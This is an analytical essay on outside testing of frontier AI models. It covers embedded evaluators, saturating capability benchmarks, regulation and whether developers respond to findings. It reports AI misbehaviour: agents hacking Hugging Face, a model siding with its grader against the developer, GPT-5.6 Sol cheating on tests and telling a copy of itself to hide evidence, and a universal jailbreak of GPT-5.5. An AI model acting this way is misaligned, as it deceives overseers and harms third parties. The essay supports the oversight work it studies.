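The greater expense is people's time, mostly for legal agreements and code review. Nobody has published a total. As an invented example, suppose eight lawyers and engineers spent four weeks on a test at $150 an hour each.

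8 people × 160 hours × $150 = $192,000

That would be far more than the computing costs in either case above. But if the same agreements and code covered six models, the cost would fall to $32,000 per model. A funder would therefore save money by paying for a standard contract and shared, approved code instead of arranging each test from scratch.

Frontier models also pose technical problems that did not arise in the pilot. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on a single GPU, but the largest models need many GPUs working together. Trask and his co-authors name encrypted clusters as their next goal. The AILuminate prompts needed only a reply, whereas an agent test also needs software tools and perhaps a simulated network to attack. Those would have to run inside the enclave too, because an outside connection could leak the test or the weights.

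### Why a test of the finished model may come too late

Outside evaluators have mostly tested the final checkpoint, the version of a model that a developer is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the model could do serious damage during that time. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

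Apollo Research's main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. OpenAI's own investigation found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that the behaviour was later reinforced. A test shortly before release would have come after the damage. METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, but the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

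Apollo Research also expects some models to develop a tendency to scheme, or work covertly against their developers, partway through training and then hide or lose it before the final checkpoint. Its evidence for this is weaker. In July 2026 it published tests of versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. In one scenario, an early version sided with its grader against the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a late version 87%. This shows behaviour can change a lot during training, but because the late version was worse, a test of the finished model would have caught the problem.

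Apollo Research wants to do this work itself and generally charges for its services, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its first two points are still hard to address with any benchmark, because testing a model can't reveal whether the company's staff ignored a warning last month.

### What the companies promised

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. According to Anthropic, six developers pledged in the White House accord of September 2026 to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge without giving any of them access to its training runs.

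According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12 to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as partners. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but falls short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported similar criticism from many AI safety researchers.

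Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly matching what its own risk assessors use. It also encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Сизов (2026) quotes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

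Anthropic compares this to regulators stationing inspectors inside large banks. The comparison is imperfect because a bank can't send its inspectors away.

The OpenAI projects are more limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff will review some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI decides whether they can see more, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends.

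Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which a team of six will look for signs that models try to subvert the people and systems controlling them. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
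| Duration | Began in October 2026 | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Four months |
| Payment | None, but METR accepts free tokens | None, but OpenAI pays for computing | Apollo Research generally charges clients a market rate |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI may request removal of any non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
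| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce publishes, but not results on internal-only models | Two public reports |

METR also has a project at OpenAI, where it will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed. METR can sample checkpoints from the run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. This comes closest to the kind of assessment Apollo Research wanted after the Hugging Face incident.

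OpenAI's terms have improved in at least one respect. In its 2025 contract excerpts, even the terms of the agreement were confidential, but Transluce and Apollo Research can now tell readers what conditions they work under. Apollo Research can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo Research faces an unusual restriction on publishing what OpenAI employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor, for example, Apollo Research can publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

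### Payment and other business

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors, and some declined.

The largest sums are in Anthropic's partnership with the consulting company Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages at least $200 million a year from each, or about 18 times this year's funding for CAISI. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that embedded evaluation has no settled funding system and no standards for access or reporting.

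Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but a harsh report on Claude could still hurt Accenture's sales. It helps companies adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients.

Goodfire's role at OpenAI also resembles consulting, and Mowshowitz considers it close to contract work. Its researchers will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, and the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's researchers, who can use them to fix problems. The work may make the models safer, but its main purpose isn't to inform the public.

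### How the contracts compare with the evaluators' demands

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on September 18, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signers ask for independence, secure funding, several evaluators with different viewpoints, openness about methods and findings, protection from retaliation, and the same access as a company's highly privileged employees.

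Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to meeting the demand for access. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce doesn't, even though Transluce founded and chairs the forum. Transluce presumably judged that limited access was better than none. It hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI even though it isn't being paid.

Accenture appears to fail the forum's independence test, which bars evaluators from having other significant business with the developer. Both developers have hired several evaluators, as the letter asks. But OpenAI's partners mostly study different subjects, so readers of their reports may rarely be able to check whether two evaluators reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

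The letter accepts redactions only to protect things like intellectual property, privacy and security, and only through a time-limited process, but OpenAI has the right to ask Transluce to remove any non-public information from its report. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. This is a bigger problem because Apollo Research's case for embedding depends partly on the dangers of models that companies use before release. The full findings will still go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company should see them.

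### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results of this new access useful. An evaluator can spend months on site and learn little if it has no specific claim to check, and it can also learn a lot that it isn't allowed to share with anyone.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes addressing the first problem by organizing the work around specific safety claims that the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. OpenAI similarly defines a safety claim as an assertion that evidence can test, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence: training didn't reward subversion, strong tests found no tendency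 towards it, no model attempted it during internal use, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

A claim that something never happens, like the third claim, requires a lot of evidence. If an evaluator reads 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no attempted subversion, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is still about 1 in 1,000, by the standard rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of transcripts.

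3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

If the company's agents produce a million transcripts a month, those could still include up to 1,000 attempts. Even that assumes the evaluator would recognise every attempt. Automated monitors can check many more transcripts, but then the claim depends on how well the monitors work, which is why Apollo Research's fourth claim matters.

METR's work at Anthropic illustrates the second problem and the value of access. METR used non-public material to examine Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and publicly concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how staff used the models had too few respondents and poorly framed questions. METR also disagreed with Anthropic about part of the next report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's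 Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

These disagreements are good evidence that METR can criticise its host, but readers are much less able to check who is right. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. METR was able to share its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

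For that assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories in the terms it announced in October. Its reason may well be sincere, and keeping secrets from competitors may slow a dangerous race. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might disagree.

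A second evaluator with the same access could help by reading the evidence independently and publishing its own conclusion. Some of the work could also use tests that others can repeat. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a similar point about METR's access, saying that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

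### Comparing one developer with another

A hospital comparing the medical advice of two models needs to test both on the same items. Secret items work well for this if the method is public and nobody has leaked the items. An enclave protects better against leaks, though so far only for a small model and simple prompts. Neither can establish whether a developer kept its safety promises, but an embedded evaluator can investigate that and can study a model months before any customer uses it.

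Findings from inside access are much harder to compare across companies. METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, while its first project at OpenAI concerns misbehaviour in one training run. Both projects could produce excellent reports, and readers still couldn't tell which company is safer. In its earlier report on four developers, METR tried not to invite such comparisons.

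Even when two evaluators ask the same question, comparing their numbers can be misleading if they select transcripts differently. Suppose an evaluator at company A reads 1,000 transcripts flagged by a monitor, which flags one transcript in 100, and finds ten attempts at sabotage. An evaluator at company B reads 1,000 transcripts chosen at random and finds two. Company A would look five times worse, even if sabotage is no more common there.

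Company A: 1% of flagged transcripts × 1% flagged = 0.01% of all transcripts

Company B: 0.2% of all transcripts

Sabotage is 20 times as common at B if A's monitor catches every attempt, but it could be more common at A if the monitor misses most of them. To tell which, a reader would need to know how each evaluator chose its transcripts and how good the monitor was, and a developer might redact either detail as confidential.

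Embedded evaluators could make their reports easier to compare by agreeing on a few common measurements. Each could read a random sample of the same size, use the same definition of sabotage, and run the same hidden test with the same computing budget. Developers would have to let them publish those results even when other parts of a report were redacted. Someone outside the companies would still have to write the hidden test and replace its items as they became too easy for models.

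## What the public and regulators lose when hard evaluations are private or missing

METR's time horizon, the best-known public measure of AI progress, was nearly saturated by early 2026. Developers who make safety claims and the officials who have to judge them rely on tests that saturate in the same way.

### Running out of failures

To find a model's 50% time horizon, METR (2026) fits a curve to the model's results. The model's chance of success on a task that takes people t hours is:

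P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since P is one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

METR fits h and β to the model's record of passes and failures. Only the failures put an upper limit on h. If a model passed every task, a higher h would always fit better, and the best estimate would be infinite. With only a few failures, the estimate is finite but depends heavily on those few tasks.

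Short tasks don't help much to tell models apart at this point. With β at 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would pass 92% of one-hour tasks, and a model with a 66-hour horizon would pass about 98%. They would pass 55% and 87% of ten-hour tasks. METR therefore needs many long tasks, but it had few. The suite it introduced in early 2026 had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest, since each measurement means paying specialists for at least a day's work.

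METR estimates the margin of error by repeatedly drawing random samples from its results, first of families of related tasks, then of tasks within them, then of attempts. Some samples leave out most of the tasks that a strong model failed, which sharply raises the estimated horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, though other accounts put the upper end at 60. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

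METR's results since 2023 imply that the horizon of the best models doubles about every 131 days, or a little over four months.

66 ÷ 5.3 ≈ 12.5, or 3.64 doublings

3.64 × 131 days ≈ 477 days

The interval covers nearly 16 months of progress, so a reader can't tell from it whether Opus 4.6 was well ahead of the trend or somewhat behind it.

Adding long tasks helps for a while. The new suite had 31 long tasks, up from 14 in the old one, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the upper end was 5.5 times the estimate.

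### Three readings for one model

A model that cheats makes the problem worse. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

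| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The largest number in the table, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts gave such a wide interval because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

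METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion was probably right, but METR, an outside evaluator, had to rely on the developer's own numbers because it could no longer answer the question with its own test.

### What METR could say by late 2026

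In mid-2026, METR still had not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Saturation may not be the only reason, because METR skips some releases anyway.

In November METR published results from a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. The new tasks let METR again give a rough figure for the newest models. However, most of the human times behind that figure are estimates, so the new suite has the same weakness as the old one, on a larger scale.

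The update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. However, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, came close to METR's standard. For now, a funder that wants hard tests can't just rely on a model to design them.

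Narrower evaluations are also becoming too easy for new models. One suite tests how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning, which matters because developers monitor models partly by reading that reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the suite's makers predicted that this time horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra is already close to saturating the suite, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* can only place the model's horizon between eight minutes and an hour.

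How much this matters depends on whether people use the chart for the doubling time or for the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons were much less robust. Counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

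The doubling time is less stable when the tasks change. When METR switched to its larger task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The time horizon would grow 4.6-fold in a year at the first rate and 6.9-fold at the second. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal steps on the chart aren't equally hard. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

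A forecaster estimating roughly how fast AI is improving can tolerate these problems, but an official deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold can't, because that decision depends on the model's absolute level of capability.

Developers have their own information about the level. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison isn't quite fair to METR, which has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. But it was possible only because the two companies chose to release their data, and outsiders can't repeat the companies' measurements.

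METR is also trying a method that is harder to saturate. In a pilot, it randomly gave people either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training script run as fast as possible in eight hours of active work. The task has no pass mark, since a script can usually run a little faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. However, the pilot used a single task, and comparing two models doesn't establish what either cannot do.

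### Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Safety claims also become weaker when models stop failing the tests behind them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that the model had saturated its cyber evaluations and could solve nearly every hacking challenge in Cybench if given 30 attempts at each. Harder simulations have replaced these challenges, but a model has now completed one of those too. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April, the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thought would take an expert 20 hours.

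Biology tests have failed in a slightly different way. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and others published in 2025, asks difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. The test is far from saturated and can still rank models, but a developer can no longer use it to show that its model knows less than a specialist. SecureBio later said that GPT-5.5 could help troubleshoot virology experiments at above expert level.

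The remaining argument is that a novice with good advice may still fail in the lab. That is plausible, but testing it requires a human uplift study with real laboratory work, which is much slower than asking the model questions.

Developers now rely on a mixture of other evidence. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones. This is partly because its results differed only modestly from those of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and partly because it still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. For cyber, Anthropic used its internal test suite, where Opus 5.5 matched or beat both comparison models, and said it saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities.

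Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied on a comparison with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had already judged Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk, and Opus 5 was no more capable overall.

Such comparisons are reasonable, particularly when the public has used the earlier model for months. But the baseline can rise with each release, as it would if a company released seven models in a row, each 10% better than the last at some dangerous task.

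1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95

Each model differs only modestly from the one before, but the last is almost twice as capable as the one the company originally assessed. Metrologists have the same problem with chains of calibrations, and they handle it by stating the uncertainty at each step. A developer could do the same, or return to a fixed test every few releases if it still had one that was hard enough.

The Opus 5.5 card also cites outside testing as consistent with Anthropic's view that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers. METR, which did part of that testing, reports that it had access for ten business days and used five tasks (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR adds that it wasn't trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so its work doesn't confirm Anthropic's official risk category.

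Some evaluations are staff surveys, such as the one Anthropic used for Opus 4.6. Employees who work with a model every day may well notice limits that a benchmark misses, but outsiders can't repeat the survey.

### What the law asks developers to do

Three sets of rules now cover evaluation by the largest developers, and all of them leave most of the testing to the companies.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols and tools. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how to comply. A developer that signs the safety chapter must assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must then send the EU AI Office a report on the model, and it must normally bring in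 independent outside evaluators too.

The code exempts a developer from outside evaluation if it can show that its model is as safe as another that has already been through the process, so the drift in comparisons could affect regulation too. A developer is also exempt if it can't find suitably qualified evaluators. Only a handful of organizations test for dangerous capabilities, so a shortage of evaluators could excuse a company from outside testing altogether.

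California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, meaning an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents.

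| Rules | Must outsiders test the model? | Can officials test it themselves? | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Normally, with exemptions | Yes, the AI Office has the legal power | Required |
| California's SB 53 | No, but the developer must disclose their role | No specific power | Normally within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No specific power | Within 72 hours |

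Without testing a model, an official in California can check whether the company has published a framework, whether its report on a new model covers everything the law requires, and whether anyone ran a cyber evaluation if the framework promised one before release. Whistleblowers, whom SB 53 protects, can help with the last of these. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including for a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

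Suppose, though, that the company writes that its model cannot meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. To prove this false, the attorney general needs evidence that the model can. Internal emails might show that employees doubted the claim, but if they sincerely believed the results of a weak test, there may be no such emails. A hard independent test would give the attorney general results to compare with the company's claim.

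In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad. In April 2026, AVERI, the nonprofit behind the secure-enclave pilot, endorsed an Illinois bill that would build on both state laws by requiring verification that companies follow their own safety policies. This would catch a company that skipped a promised test, but not one that ran the test after it had become too easy.

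The EU is in a stronger position because the AI Office can demand access and is buying tests of its own. Even there, a duty to use state-of-the-art evaluations only requires developers to use the best tests available. If every available cyber test is saturated, a developer can comply fully and still have no good evidence that its model is safe.

### GPT-5.5 and the fix nobody outside could check

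The case of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows how much an official evaluator can learn when a developer agrees to testing. The AI Security Institute tested the model before release and judged it the most capable in the world on individual cyber tasks. Overall, it seemed about as good at carrying out an attack as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, or slightly worse. Anthropic had restricted Mythos to selected organizations, while OpenAI planned to release a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests from ordinary users.

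The institute also tested those safeguards, and after six hours its experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the model's refusals across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. The institute wasn't able to run the tests it needed to confirm this, and OpenAI released the model.

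Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that no company should make that decision alone. It acknowledged that the new safeguards might work and that OpenAI had other defences, such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious accounts.

OpenAI's evidence was relevant but limited. Blocking the jailbreaks that testers already know about doesn't show how long an expert would need to find a new one, and that was what the institute had measured. A second attempt need not have been long. If the safeguards were no better than before, and finding a jailbreak took six hours on average, the chance of finding none in 18 hours would be:

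e^(−18/6) = e^(−3) ≈ 5%

An unsuccessful search of about 18 expert hours would therefore have been fairly good evidence of an improvement. A careful tester would want to search for longer, because one successful search is too little data to estimate the average search time reliably. The labour would have cost very little compared with running a suite of long agent tasks.

The institute didn't get a proper chance to test the version that OpenAI shipped, and it had no power to delay the release until it did, so money for harder tests wouldn't have settled this dispute. Its published capability results did help, because they let outsiders see that two companies had models of similar cyber ability and had made opposite decisions about who could use them. If the institute had kept those results private, few people would have known there was anything to argue about.

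### No common yardstick for open models

The day after GPT-5.5 came out, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4, a model whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek said V4 was three to six months behind the leading models. American lawmakers were advancing several bills on chip exports to China that same week, so the size of the gap mattered for policy.

Such a claim is hard to check. At a doubling time of 131 days, a model three months behind would have about 62% of the leader's time horizon, and one six months behind about 38%. If the leader's horizon were 12 hours, the follower's would be between 4.6 and 7.4 hours. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 alone is much wider, from 5.3 to 66 hours. A direct comparison would be somewhat more precise than this suggests, because both models would attempt the same tasks and some of the errors would cancel out. But if both passed nearly all of the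 tasks, the remaining ones would provide little information about the gap.

Open weights let an evaluator test a model without the developer's permission. METR tested several DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 without any involvement from the companies. The latest open-model report METR lists is from June of that year, although it added a time horizon for another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November. METR still has to find a hosting company that runs the weights correctly and doesn't keep the secret tasks. Two hosts can get different results from the same model, and a reader may not know which host an evaluator used.

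Timing also matters more for open-weight models. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can restrict access, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. An independent result six months after release may help show how far behind a country's developers are, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

### What people learn without public tests

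Governments can learn a lot from tests they don't publish. The AI Security Institute found a serious weakness in GPT-5.5 before release, and OpenAI says it acted on the finding. That may have protected people who never heard about the test. Officials in Washington may be learning as much under the undisclosed US framework, but Marcus points out that almost nobody knows what is in it.

Private testing can also uncover things that no benchmark would. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR signed a confidentiality agreement to get such information, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked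 conclusions that depended on non-public information.

Private testing mainly benefits the organizations that take part. When Anthropic limited Mythos to American organizations and the UK's institute, central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried that they were at a disadvantage. With a published method and result, they could have learned roughly what they faced, even without access to the model.

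Real incidents also provide evidence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, demonstrating a capability that nobody could dismiss as an artefact of a contrived test. METR says it investigated the incident and that its president, Chris Painter, later gave written testimony to the US Senate on it and on wider patterns in the risks from AI agents.

Relying on incidents instead of tests, though, means somebody has to be harmed first. Incidents also give only a lower bound on what models can do. A year without a known AI-assisted biological attack is weak evidence that models can't help with one, since perhaps nobody capable tried. And an incident is informative only if people notice it. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour.

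### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

A more basic challenge to funding hard evaluations is that developers may ignore the results. The best evidence is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors. They collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organizations, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

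Most findings didn't call for any action. The researchers classified 211 as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. They then looked for company responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. They counted a response only if it was a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had publicly documented it and attributed it to the finding.

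No such response: 154 of 179, or 86%

Such a response: 25 of 179, or 14%

Governments didn't do much better. The researchers found a documented effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action.

Developers may have acted on some of the 86% of findings that drew no public response. A company may fix a flaw quietly to avoid advertising it, or release a better model without crediting the university group that exposed the problem. If companies had quietly dealt with half of these 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57%, not 14%. The study can't distinguish such cases from neglect, and it concludes only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses.

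Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that better tests alone will make AI safer. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, most AI evaluators are not backed by a regulator, so a developer can read an alarming report and change nothing.

Evaluations can still be useful even if developers don't respond. A hospital may choose another model, an insurer may raise its price, or a legislator may see a reason for a law. The study wasn't designed to capture customers' decisions, so it probably understates the total effect of the findings, though nobody knows by how much.

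The Belfer Center researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up. A simple version would require a developer to answer each serious finding in writing within 60 days and let the evaluator retest any fix. It would have allowed the AI Security Institute to test GPT-5.5 again. It would also make the next such study much easier to interpret, because a developer that didn't answer would be breaking the rules as well as leaving a gap in the public record.
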